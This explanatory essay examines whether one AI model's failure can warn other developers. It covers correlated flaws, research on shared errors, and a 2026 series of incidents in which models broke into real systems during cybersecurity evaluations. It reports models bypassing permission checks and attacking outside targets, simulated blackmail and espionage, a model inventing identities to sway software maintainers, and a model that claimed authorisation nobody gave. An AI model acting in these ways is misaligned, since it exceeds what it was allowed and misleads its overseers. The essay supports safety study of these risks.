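# Staggered failures across diverse AI models as early warnings

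## What would it mean for one AI model's failure to warn the makers of others?

Large AI models from different companies work in similar ways and learn from similar data, so a defect in one may exist in others. If the defect causes trouble in one model some months before it does in the rest, the other developers have a chance to find and fix it first. Such staggered failures matter to AI safety because they affect whether people can learn about dangerous behaviour from mild early cases or have to prevent it before it ever occurs.

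In a hypothetical case, developers A, B and C each sell a model that does administrative work on customers' computers. Training rewarded all three models for finishing tasks, with no penalty for bypassing a permission check along the way. These checks rarely block anything in everyday use, so the models normally behave well. In March, a customer asks A's model to free some disk space. When a permission check blocks the deletion, the model finds an administrator's password in a file, uses it, and erases a week of sales records. The customer restores them from a backup and complains to A. B's and C's models would do the same, but they won't face that situation until June and September, respectively.

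B and C can benefit only if they learn enough about the March event to suspect their own models. B then has to finish its repair before June, and C before September.

### The basic terms

The three models share a latent flaw, a defect in a model or its surroundings that has not yet caused a visible failure. A failure is an event in which a latent flaw produces behaviour the developer did not want. In March the flaw causes a visible failure in A's model but remains latent in the other two.

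The terms "fault" and "failure" come from engineering, where their usage varies. Wood, Korsah and colleagues (2015) compared definitions from standards that apply to nuclear plant control systems in *Taxonomy for Common-Cause Failure Vulnerability and Mitigation*. In software engineering, a fault is a flaw that stays in the system until some condition activates it and causes a failure. Dependability specialists instead use "failure" for an event and "fault" for the broken state that follows it. Wood and colleagues chose the software engineers' order because it suits descriptions of vulnerability. The same order applies here, since a warning is useful only before the flaw in the other models causes damage.

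People who collect reports about AI systems make slightly different distinctions. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a "flaw" as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not harm has followed. They define an "incident" as a real-world event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation. A latent flaw is a flaw in their sense that has not yet shown itself. A failure may be milder than an incident, because unwanted behaviour in a closed test counts as a failure even if it harms nobody.

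Latent flaws can lie outside the model. When Claude models broke into outside companies during security tests in 2026, a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic, which develops Claude, nor its testing partner knew about the misconfiguration, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026).

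Misalignment is a narrower term than failure. It means that a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. A's model pursued the aim that the customer had set, but by means that A never intended, so its flaw is a case of misalignment. A model that misreads a date and deletes the wrong folder has also failed, but nobody would call that misalignment. Real incidents can be hard to classify. Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, because the models had received false information about their internet access. Yet one of the models carried on after recognising that its target was probably real. The classification matters to other developers because they should check their test networks if the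 trouble lay in the network, but their training if it lay in the model.

Models are separately trained if their weights come from different training runs by different developers, even if their data, methods and suppliers overlap. Weights are the strengths of the connections between a model's simple processing units, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, and an algorithm corrects the weights when the output is wrong. In the later stage, post-training, the developer trains the model further on people's feedback and on tasks.

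A, B and C could easily overlap in both stages. Their developers can all use much of the text on the public internet, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most leading models use the same basic network design, the transformer. Developers have more room to choose their own feedback and tasks in post-training, but a published method or a shared supplier of training tasks can still give all three models the same bad habit. Post-training has also become more important because, according to the same report, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from it and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone.

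### Five conditions for a useful warning

The March failure protects B and C only if five conditions hold. Take any one away and the invented case goes wrong.

- The first failure is survivable. Otherwise: A's model runs at thousands of firms and erases their backups too, and the damage is so wide that repairing B's and C's models no longer helps.
- Someone notices it. Otherwise: the customer blames a broken disk, restores the records and never calls A.
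- Someone works out its cause. Otherwise: A blames the exposed password, everyone hides their passwords, and in June B's model finds another way round the check.
- The other models share the flaw. Otherwise: B and C had penalised such shortcuts in training all along, and they spend weeks looking for a defect they do not have.
- Lead time exceeds response time. Otherwise: B's model meets the same situation in April, while B is still waiting for A's account of what happened.

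Whether a failure is "survivable" has to be judged from the position of the people who would act on the lesson. A failure that bankrupts A's customer is a disaster for that customer but survivable for B, C and the public. Even a survivable failure may not change what anyone does. One that shows a danger clearly enough to do so is usually called a warning shot, and it remains unclear which events would qualify. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks which warning shots would matter to key decision makers, how people could learn the right lessons from them, and whether researchers could set up controlled scenarios that serve as convincing warning shots. A staged failure would be survivable by design, but B might dismiss it as artificial.

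Whether anyone notices a failure depends partly on what kind it is. *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009), an International Atomic Energy Agency guide to instrumentation and control ("I&C") systems in nuclear plants, distinguishes a protection system that acts when it should not from one that fails to act when it should. Operators notice unwanted action at once because equipment starts or stops, but a failure to act stays hidden until a test or an accident calls for the system to work. According to the guide, unwanted action generally has a limited effect on safety, so the reactor failures that are easiest to notice tend to be the milder ones. There is no assurance that an AI model's unwanted actions will be easy to notice or mild. A's model acted when it should not have, yet the customer could have mistaken the result for a broken disk. Hamit reports that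 in the Claude cases, the two organisations Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions themselves.

Understanding the cause means looking beyond the circumstances that triggered the failure. The exposed password and the blocked deletion explain why A's model failed in March, but it was liable to fail at all because of its training. A developer who removes only those circumstances prevents one way of failing and leaves the flaw in place. The standards that Wood and colleagues reviewed make a similar point about what they call systematic failures, which follow from a definite cause such as a design error: only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the like can eliminate them.

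Diagnosis of this depth takes time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated August 31, describes an in-depth analysis as still under way a month after the company had reported its incidents. But B can sometimes act without fully understanding the failure. If it knows only that models like its own sometimes use passwords they come across, it can withdraw its model from any machine that holds passwords. This measure is crude and customers will dislike it, but it protects them while the diagnosis continues.

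The sharing condition has some support from people who work on flaw reports. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call flaws "transferable" when a weakness in one system is often present in another. Appel told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that this happens among systems with similar training data or architectures. "Often" is too imprecise for B to decide how much work to put into the search, which would depend on whether the chance of sharing the flaw was closer to one in ten or nine in ten. The shared flaws that make A's failure informative to B also put B's customers at risk.

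The list doesn't include disclosure as a separate condition because it is part of response time, which runs from the first failure until the other developers have repaired their models. That period covers noticing, disclosure, diagnosis and repair. If A tells nobody, B's response time never ends, and the fifth condition fails however long the lead time is. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found that organisations that receive reports of AI flaws do not share them with other groups by default.

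The probabilities of the conditions holding also multiply. Suppose each condition has a four-in-five chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or about one in three. The four-in-five figure is made up, but it shows how all five conditions together may be unlikely to hold even if each one is likely to.

### When failures occur, are found and become public

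Failures can occur in one order, while developers discover them in a second and disclose them in a third, so the sequence of news reports may not match the sequence of events.

In a variant of the invented case, C's model had already failed in January, at a customer that blamed the loss on a hardware fault. A's model still fails in March, and A learns of it at once but publishes nothing until May. C discovers its January failure in April, while going through old logs, and publishes that month.

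| | C's model | A's model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure occurs | January | March |
| Developer discovers it | April | March |
| Developer discloses it | April | May |

Lead time is measured between failures, but other developers can begin to act only at disclosure. C's model failed in January and B's in June, which is a lead time of five months, but B did not learn of C's failure until April, which left it two months to act. A could not have used C's warning at all, because its own model had failed a month before C published. Someone who follows only the news may wrongly conclude that A ignored a clear warning, since C's report appeared in April and A's in May.

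The real incidents partly followed this pattern. OpenAI's disclosure about its own models on July 21, 2026 prompted the review in which Anthropic found its three incidents, the earliest of which dated back to April, according to Hamit. Anthropic discovered all three on July 24 and disclosed them on July 30. After a warning, people search their records and tend to find old failures in a batch, so several disclosures within a few weeks are weak evidence that several models failed that close together.

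### Shared cause and shared trigger

Models sometimes fail together because one event exposes a flaw they share. Suppose two cars leave the factory with the same faulty brake part, which holds in ordinary traffic but gives way under hard braking. If one driver brakes hard in October and the other not until spring, the manufacturer can recall the second car in between. On an icy night, however, both drivers may have to brake hard within the same hour, too soon for a recall to reach the second car. The faulty part is a shared cause, meaning something that gives several systems the same latent flaw, and the icy night is a shared trigger, a single event that turns that flaw into failure in several of them at once.

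According to the IAEA's nuclear safety guide, a fault can strike several systems together only if they share it and are susceptible to the same trigger at the same time. A standard that Wood and colleagues cite adds that components with the same latent fault may fail together or at random times, depending on the kind of fault and what triggers it. Systems that share a fault can therefore fail far apart in time.

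The IAEA guide counts failures as concurrent if the interval between them is too short for repair or recovery. By that test, two failures a month apart are concurrent if the repair takes two months. Failures are therefore concurrent exactly when the fifth condition is not met, because the lead time is shorter than the time needed to respond.

The engineers' term "common-cause failure" needs some care because its definitions differ on timing. The term is current regulatory language and appears in the title of *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), a guidance document from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. Some definitions require only that several failures result from a single cause, while the IAEA's also requires that they be concurrent. Staggered failures like those of A, B and C are common-cause failures under the broader definition, but not under the IAEA's if B and C have time to make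 repairs.

The comparison with reactors is limited because the backup channels of a plant's safety system usually run identical software, which, according to the IAEA guide, can be expected to respond identically to the same inputs. The models of A, B and C have different weights, and their customers ask for different things. An event that triggers a flaw in one model may not trigger it in another that has the same flaw, so staggered failures are somewhat more likely among these models than among identical channels.

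A shared trigger could still remove that advantage. Suppose the trigger in March is an operating-system update, rather than one customer's request, and it adds permission checks to most office computers overnight. By noon all three models have met a blocked deletion, found a password and used it. The customers can still recover their records and A can trace the cause to its training, but B and C have had no time to act on what A learned.

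## Do separately trained models have the same flaws?

When A's model erases a week of sales records in March, B has to guess how likely its own model is to do the same. The likelihood depends on how common the flaw is among models of this kind and how strongly it is correlated between them.

### What one failure says about another model

Suppose that each developer's model has the flaw with probability p, and that r is the correlation between any two models. If r is 0, the discovery that A's model has the flaw does not change the chance that B's has it. If r is 1, either both models have it or neither does. The chance that both have it is

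P(A and B) = p² + r × p(1 − p).

The first term, p², is the chance that two unrelated models both have the flaw by coincidence, and the second is what the correlation adds. Dividing by p, the chance that A's model has the flaw, gives the chance that B's model has it, given that A's does:

P(B given A) = p + r(1 − p).

If p is 0.2 and r is 0.5, B's chance of having the flaw rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The chance that both models have it is 0.12, compared with 0.04 for unrelated models. The table keeps p at 0.2 and varies the correlation.

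| Correlation r | Chance that B has the flaw, given that A does | Chance that both have it | Chance that at least one has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With no correlation, A's failure is uninformative, and B has as much reason to search its model as it had in February. More correlation makes the warning more valuable but also increases the danger to B's customers. The average number of flawed models stays the same throughout the table, but as correlation rises, trouble arises less often and affects more developers when it does. A useful warning therefore needs models with similar flaws that show at different times, but the formula does not include timing.

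How much B learns from A's failure also depends on how common the flaw is. If nine models in ten have it and r is 0.5, A's failure raises B's chance of having it only from 0.9 to 0.95, and B should have been searching for it anyway. If one model in a hundred has it, the same correlation raises B's chance from 0.01 to about 0.5. For rare flaws, B's chance after A's failure is close to r.

The formula treats p as known, but B would seldom know it. Suppose that in February B thought either 5% or 35% of such models had the flaw, with both figures equally likely. B would then have estimated a 20% chance that its own model had the flaw. A's failure makes the higher figure seven times as likely as the lower one, which raises B's estimate to about 31%, even if the flaw arises independently in each model. The first appearance of a new kind of failure is informative partly because it shows that the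 failure can happen.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same reasoning to one AI model that writes software and another that checks it. The chance that a flaw gets past both is the product of their separate failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive if they tend to fail in the same situations. It usually is positive, because some situations are hard for any model. Ghanem proposes to measure the effect by running both models on cases with known flaws and dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if their failures were independent. In the example with r at 0.5, that ratio is 0.12 / 0.04 = 3.

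Ghanem also argues that independence is a property of a pair of models over a range of situations, not of a single model. For example, A's and B's models might fail together on permission checks but independently on dates. Using different vendors doesn't guarantee independence either, because their models may have overlapping training data or related weights, or run with the same tools and instructions.

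### Shared mistakes in exams and programs

Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from exam questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 language models. One dataset contained 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Another contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. Including right answers would have made any two good models look alike.

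Among the 71 models on Helm, the average pair gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both got wrong. Each question has three wrong answers, so choosing among them at random would have produced 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Every pair on the leaderboard and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict.

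Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same basic design. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. On Helm, their fitted equation predicts agreement above 70% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this carries over to more serious flaws, the leading developers have the most to learn from one another's failures, because their models are the most likely to fail in the same ways.

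Public information about how models were made doesn't always show which ones are alike. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong, so they are not values of r, and the 60% matches the 0.6 in the worked example only by coincidence. Some of the agreement also comes from the questions. If one wrong option looks right to almost any careful reader, two unrelated models will both choose it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

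Their simulation of a job market shows how such similarities add up across many models. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, the share was about 20%. Some of those applicants were surely unsuited to the job, so part of the agreement was correct.

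A latent flaw stays hidden until something triggers it, unlike a mistake on an exam question, which shows at once. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) came closer to testing for such flaws. It repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-interception program without talking to each other. The programs still tended to fail on the same inputs. The new version replaced the programmers with coding agents, which are language models equipped with software that lets them write, run and correct code. Ron and colleagues used 23 models in five agent systems, each writing in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screen of 200 test cases and were then tested on a million random inputs.

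Those 48 programs had all passed the screen, so any faults left in them were latent. On the million inputs, 21 of the programs failed at least once. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429.

In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of these pairs, and their failures had no positive correlation in another 50. Programs from different systems thus tended to have either the same fault or unrelated ones. Pairs from the same system failed on exactly the same inputs somewhat more often, in 34 of 52 cases. The most common fault, which many programs shared, was computing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

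A fault of this kind could easily appear at different times in different places. Ron and colleagues also combined the programs into groups of three that decided by majority vote. The worst groups failed on 419 of the million inputs, or about one in 2,400, each time because at least two members failed on the same input. Two customers who each ran such a group on their own random inputs would wait about 2,400 inputs on average for the first failure, but one might see it on the first day and the other a month later.

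The experiment covered a single task, with one program for each combination of agent system, model and language, and another run would give different counts. But other programming errors follow a similar pattern. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable to attack. The rate differed only slightly between models, and they made broadly the same errors.

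### Predicting which models fail alike

B wants to know in advance whose failures to worry about. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to estimate this from ordinary text. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 38 models, about 190,000 answers in all, and used a compression program to compare the models in pairs.

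Such a program shortens a text by exploiting patterns in it. If two answers compressed together are much shorter than the two compressed separately, they share patterns. Some of those patterns reflect only which characters a model uses most. To remove their effect, Tieman and Markou randomly scrambled the characters in each answer 20 times and measured the distances between the scrambled texts. They then subtracted the part of the original distance that the scrambled texts could explain. The remainder is their estimate of how differently two models produce text, which they call "inferred generative-process diversity".

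They next gave the models questions from ten benchmarks and recorded how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer. For each pair, they used the behaviour of the other 36 models to estimate how often the two would agree by chance, so a wrong answer common to most models does not count as a special similarity between two of them. This partly addresses the problem with the study by Kim and colleagues.

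More diverse pairs of models had fewer failures in common. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for the models' ability and for differences in the meaning of their answers. The index of shared failure, where 0 is the level expected by chance, fell from 0.167 in the least diverse fifth of pairs to 0.086 in the most diverse fifth. It barely changed with differences in meaning alone, from 0.141 in the fifth of pairs whose answers differed least to 0.139 in the fifth whose answers differed most, so two models can give quite different answers and still be prone to the same errors.

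An association of this size would help B only a little in deciding which warnings to take seriously. The estimate was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. The study is observational, and Tieman and Markou leave open whether a group of models chosen for their diversity would be more resilient. The models they tested answered questions and did not have the tools and permissions that A's model used to erase the records.

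### Misbehaviour in the same tests

Wrong exam answers and faulty programs are failures of competence. Misalignment may be distributed differently among models, because it depends more on post-training, where developers' choices vary more.

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, in simulated scenarios where an obstacle blocked the model's goal. According to Anthropic's summary, reprinted as survey material in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major developer showed at least some willingness to act harmfully when that was necessary to reach the goal. Some resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage. Anthropic called this behavior "agentic misalignment". The same models would normally refuse harmful requests, so the flaw was hidden in everyday use. At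 the time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside a simulation.

This is fairly strong evidence that models from many developers can have a tendency of this kind at the same time, but much weaker evidence about r. "At least some" willingness covers both a model that resorts to blackmail once in a hundred runs and one that does so in most of them. And if nearly every model has the flaw in this loose sense, p is close to 1, and B learns little from a failure in A's model that it should not have assumed already.

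Tests that compare degrees of misbehaviour show larger differences between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 29, 2026), by the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI, compares how well safeguards prevented four leading models from helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tried the same attacks on each model's safeguards under the same conditions. It measured how much an attacker with its toolkit would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets past the safeguards for more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

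| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Below $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 across all domains; $24 for cyber attacks alone |

The higher figure, $14,000, is more than 200 times the lower one, $58. FAR.AI attributes the stronger safeguards to more than a year of steady investment, and says every weakness it found belongs to a known class that other developers already defend against. On this evidence, four models can face the same dangers while only two have the weakness, because their developers put different amounts of work into preventing it.

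The leaderboard is limited as evidence on latent flaws. It covers only four models, far too few to estimate r. It tests whether a model resists misuse, and failing that test does not show that the model is pursuing aims of its own. FAR.AI also warns that its figures reflect a sample of attacks, and that the lack of a known universal jailbreak does not certify a model as secure.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, another comparison by FAR.AI, found a similar split without using any jailbreaks. It tested whether models would agree to write persuasive messages on extreme topics such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models complied with almost no such requests, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them. Since an earlier FAR.AI test of the same kind, the GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had become worse. How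 much models share a flaw can therefore change between releases, so B cannot rely on a comparison with last year's version of A's model.

Whether models share a flaw depends on how broadly one describes it, so these results disagree less than they seem to. The broad description "can behave harmfully under pressure" fit every major developer's models in Anthropic's test, while the narrower "has a universal jailbreak that costs less than $300 to find" fit two models out of four. In the invented case, "breaks rules" almost certainly fits B's model to some degree but is too broad to suggest a particular repair, while "uses a password found in a file" leaves out other ways around the check. The most useful description for B is between these two and identifies the training fault that a repair would have to correct.

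### Different training methods, same conditions of failure

B might expect to be safe because it trained its model by a different method. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines this expectation by comparing seven alignment techniques (methods for making a model pursue the aims its developers intend) with seven conditions under which such techniques might fail.

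Dung and Mai start from defence in depth, the practice of stacking several protections so that one can fail without disaster. If ten techniques each fail independently with probability 0.1, they all fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they fail under exactly the same conditions, that probability is still 0.1, and nine of the techniques add no protection. Dung and Mai consider techniques stacked on one system, but the reasoning extends to developers who each rely on a different technique.

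Three of the seven techniques train a model on feedback or labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the outputs they prefer more likely. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces some or all of those people with another model that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor labels examples for a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger model will outperform it. Dung and Mai conclude that these three techniques share almost all their failure conditions, because all three adjust a conventionally pretrained model. The table lists the main failure conditions.

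| Condition | Why the training may then fail |
|---|---|
| Abilities become extreme or grow in sudden jumps | The supervisor can no longer judge the model's work |
| Deceptive alignment appears early | The model only pretends to have the intended aims while in training |
| Emergent misalignment | Further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behaviour in unrelated areas |
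| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | The feedback is unreliable |
| The model generalises badly | Good behaviour does not carry over to situations unlike those in training |

A developer that uses human feedback and one that uses AI feedback may thus look different but have much the same weaknesses. They might fail at different times, though. According to Dung and Mai, human feedback breaks down once a model's work is too far beyond what people can assess, while AI feedback is at risk if a new model is suddenly much more capable than the one that evaluates it. If abilities grew gradually, the developer that relies on people could have problems first, and the other would have some time to learn from them.

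The remaining techniques differ more. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model but could fail if the two collude. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, and Dung and Mai think it might prevent emergent misalignment but could miss deception that arises early. Two other proposals depart further from current practice. Scientist AI would explain and predict without pursuing goals, and iterated amplification would have a person divide hard tasks among weaker AI systems and then train a stronger system on the combined result. Dung and Mai consider both promising but think they would be expensive or perform worse, so competing companies have little reason to adopt them.

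A developer that did adopt such a method would be less likely to share A's flaw. For the same reason, it would learn less from A's warning, and A and B would learn less about their own models from its failures.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. They argue from how each technique works, with some support from published experiments, and did not measure any joint failures. They also covered only some techniques and conditions. Combining several techniques could create weaknesses that none of them has alone, or remove some that they all share.

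### Correlation in serious misalignment

None of these studies estimates r for serious misalignment, where a warning would matter most. Such flaws are presumably rare, and for a rare flaw, the chance that B's model has it after A's model has failed is close to r. If one model in a hundred has the flaw, that chance is about 11% when r is 0.1 and about 90% when r is 0.9. The evidence on exam errors does not show which value of r is closer to the truth.

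Testers could start from Ghanem's ratio. They would put every developer's model through the same situations, record which models misbehave in each, and compare the number of joint failures with the number expected if the models failed independently. Anthropic's study of 16 models had roughly this design, but a result for simulated blackmail would hold only for situations like those in the simulation. A test may also miss the flaw, since a model that hides its aims may behave well whenever it is being observed.

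Reports of real incidents are not enough to show how often separately trained models share flaws. Suppose one developer publishes a failure and others search their own models for the same flaw. A developer that finds it may publish the result, but one that finds nothing has little reason to. Counting only published cases would therefore overestimate how often models share flaws. A fair count also needs the negative results, with enough detail about each search to show whether it could have found the flaw.

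The number of leading developers is also small. With five developers, a single flaw yields only five yes-or-no answers, and two positives could easily arise whether r was 0 or 0.5. Researchers could estimate r better by pooling many different flaws, but most of those flaws would be mild, because developers try to remove the serious ones before release. For now, B has to choose how hard to search without a measured value of r.

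## What happened in 2026 when one laboratory's failure alerted the others?

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own test records, and it found break-ins that nobody had noticed. OpenAI and Meta reported further cases in August, and Google confirmed its own in September. These incidents are the closest real counterpart to the invented case of A, B and C.

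All of the incidents took place in cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer or an outside tester has a model attack practice systems to see how far it gets. Most were "capture-the-flag" exercises, where the model is given a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag, from another machine. Testers switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what the model could do without them. Outsiders are then protected mainly by the isolation of the test environment and, if that fails, by the model itself refraining from attacking them.

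### The order of events

The table lists the incidents roughly in the order they occurred. Irregular, which appears in most rows, is a security-testing company that builds and runs evaluation environments for several AI developers.

| Models and test | Occurrence | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), Irregular's environment | January | August | September 9 |
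| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model, Irregular's environment | Earliest in April | July 24 | July 30 |
| Gemini (Google), Irregular's environment | May | Late July | September 18 |
| OpenAI models, OpenAI's own environment (the Hugging Face breach) | July 11–13 | Mid-July | July 21 |
| An OpenAI model, Irregular's environment | By late July | By July 29 | August 4 |
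| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta), Irregular's environment | By early August | By early August | August 5 or 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), UK AI Security Institute's environment | From July 25 | July 28 | August 4 |

Hugging Face detected, contained and announced the attack on its systems. The following week, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) reported that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible.

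Anthropic began to search its records two days after OpenAI raised the alarm on July 21. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it stopped all its cyber evaluations that same day, after finding runs in which a model might have reached the internet. It identified three incidents on July 24 and told Irregular about them on July 27. On July 29 Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had attacked a real website from the same testing environment, as OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4. Irregular contacted Google at about the same time. OpenAI's alarm thus seems to have led, through Anthropic and their shared supplier Irregular, to OpenAI learning of a second failure of its own within eight days.

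At least three failures, in January, April and May, preceded the one that raised the alarm. The January case took longest to find. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of records that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across that set, which included the January incident, in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

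In 2026 people noticed the most serious failure first, whereas in nuclear plants, according to the IAEA guide, the failures that operators notice most easily tend to be the milder ones. The Hugging Face attack compromised a whole platform, and the victim's security team caught it. Most of the organisations affected by the quieter intrusions did not know about them, and those intrusions left traces in test records that nobody had read closely.

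If someone had read the January record at the time, Irregular would have had about three months to close the connection before the next known failure in April, and about four before Google's in May. That would probably have been enough. After the problem came to light in July, Irregular took roughly two weeks to cut off all internet access for the models it tests, judging by The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026), published on August 9. The warning failed because nobody noticed the first failure. An alert in January might still not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because that breach began in a different environment with a different flaw.

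### One supplier, one open connection

Anthropic had told each of its models that it was in a simulation without internet access, but this was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. ComplexDiscovery notes that Irregular also operated the environments in Meta's case and in the OpenAI case of August 4, and Willison (2026) quotes a report that adds Google's case. Models from four developers therefore ran in environments with the same latent flaw, which came from a shared supplier.

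OpenAI's two incidents are easy to confuse. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal OpenAI evaluation in an environment without direct internet access, which the models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software vulnerability. Irregular's environment already had an open internet connection. The Next Web's August article counts the Hugging Face breach among the Irregular cases, but OpenAI states that they are separate. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports Irregular's position that its cases involved no "sandbox escape" (a sandbox is a sealed environment for running software that might do damage).

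A developer worried about the Hugging Face breach should make its sandboxes harder to escape, while one worried about the Irregular cases should check that its sandboxes are sealed in the first place. Anthropic looked for models that had reached the internet from sealed environments, as OpenAI's had, and found that some of its environments had never been sealed. In the invented case, B searches for the flaw that A reported. Anthropic's experience suggests that searching for any failure with a similar outcome can be more useful.

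The open connection produced failures months apart because it did no harm until a model looked outside, and different circumstances led models to do so. Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag in its practice target, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. The internal Anthropic model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. OpenAI's model, like Opus 4.7, attacked a real site that shared a name with a fictional target.

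Such circumstances were rare. Of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review, six ended in an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. This rate is rough because four of the six runs were repeats of one scenario, and the review included every run in which Claude could have had internet access, whether or not it did. But a flaw that causes trouble this rarely can easily go unnoticed for months, and will then appear at different times for different developers by chance.

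The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the fault lay in the supply chain for evaluations, not in four independent model failures. The shared environment explains why so many cases came from one company's tests, but not why the models attacked the real systems they found. The incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is evidence that the models contributed.

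The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It named the networks they were allowed to attack but did not tell them how they could use the internet. Models took 19 unsanctioned actions outside those networks. OpenAI reports that two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and that in one of them its model reused an access token that the other laboratory's agent had left in public view. The rest involved Mythos 5, which invented identities and tried to influence the maintainers of real open-source software. ComplexDiscovery adds that the attempts failed and that the institute found no resulting harm. Unclear instructions contributed to these actions, but no misconfiguration by Irregular did.

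These cases show that models from four separate developers could attack real systems when they had the opportunity, but they are not enough to estimate the correlation r that was missing from the previous section. That would also require knowing how many runs each developer's models completed in Irregular's environments, how often they had the opportunity to attack outside systems, and whether any other developer's models had the opportunity but did not attack.

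### How the models behaved when their targets looked real

Anthropic's July report described three models that responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. The internal model, the newest, concluded that its target was real and stopped. According to Google, Gemini also stopped. Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might be responding more appropriately.

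Anthropic's later assessment, published on September 9, tested this impression by replaying the incidents. Anthropic restarted each model many times from chosen points in the record, sometimes after editing the evidence it saw, and counted how often the model continued. The replays gave a less reassuring picture of all three models.

Opus 4.7 seems to have taken permission into account without checking whether it had any. The model acted against the site in 69% of replays, and in 67% when researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. When researchers asked the model whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, it said every time that nobody had.

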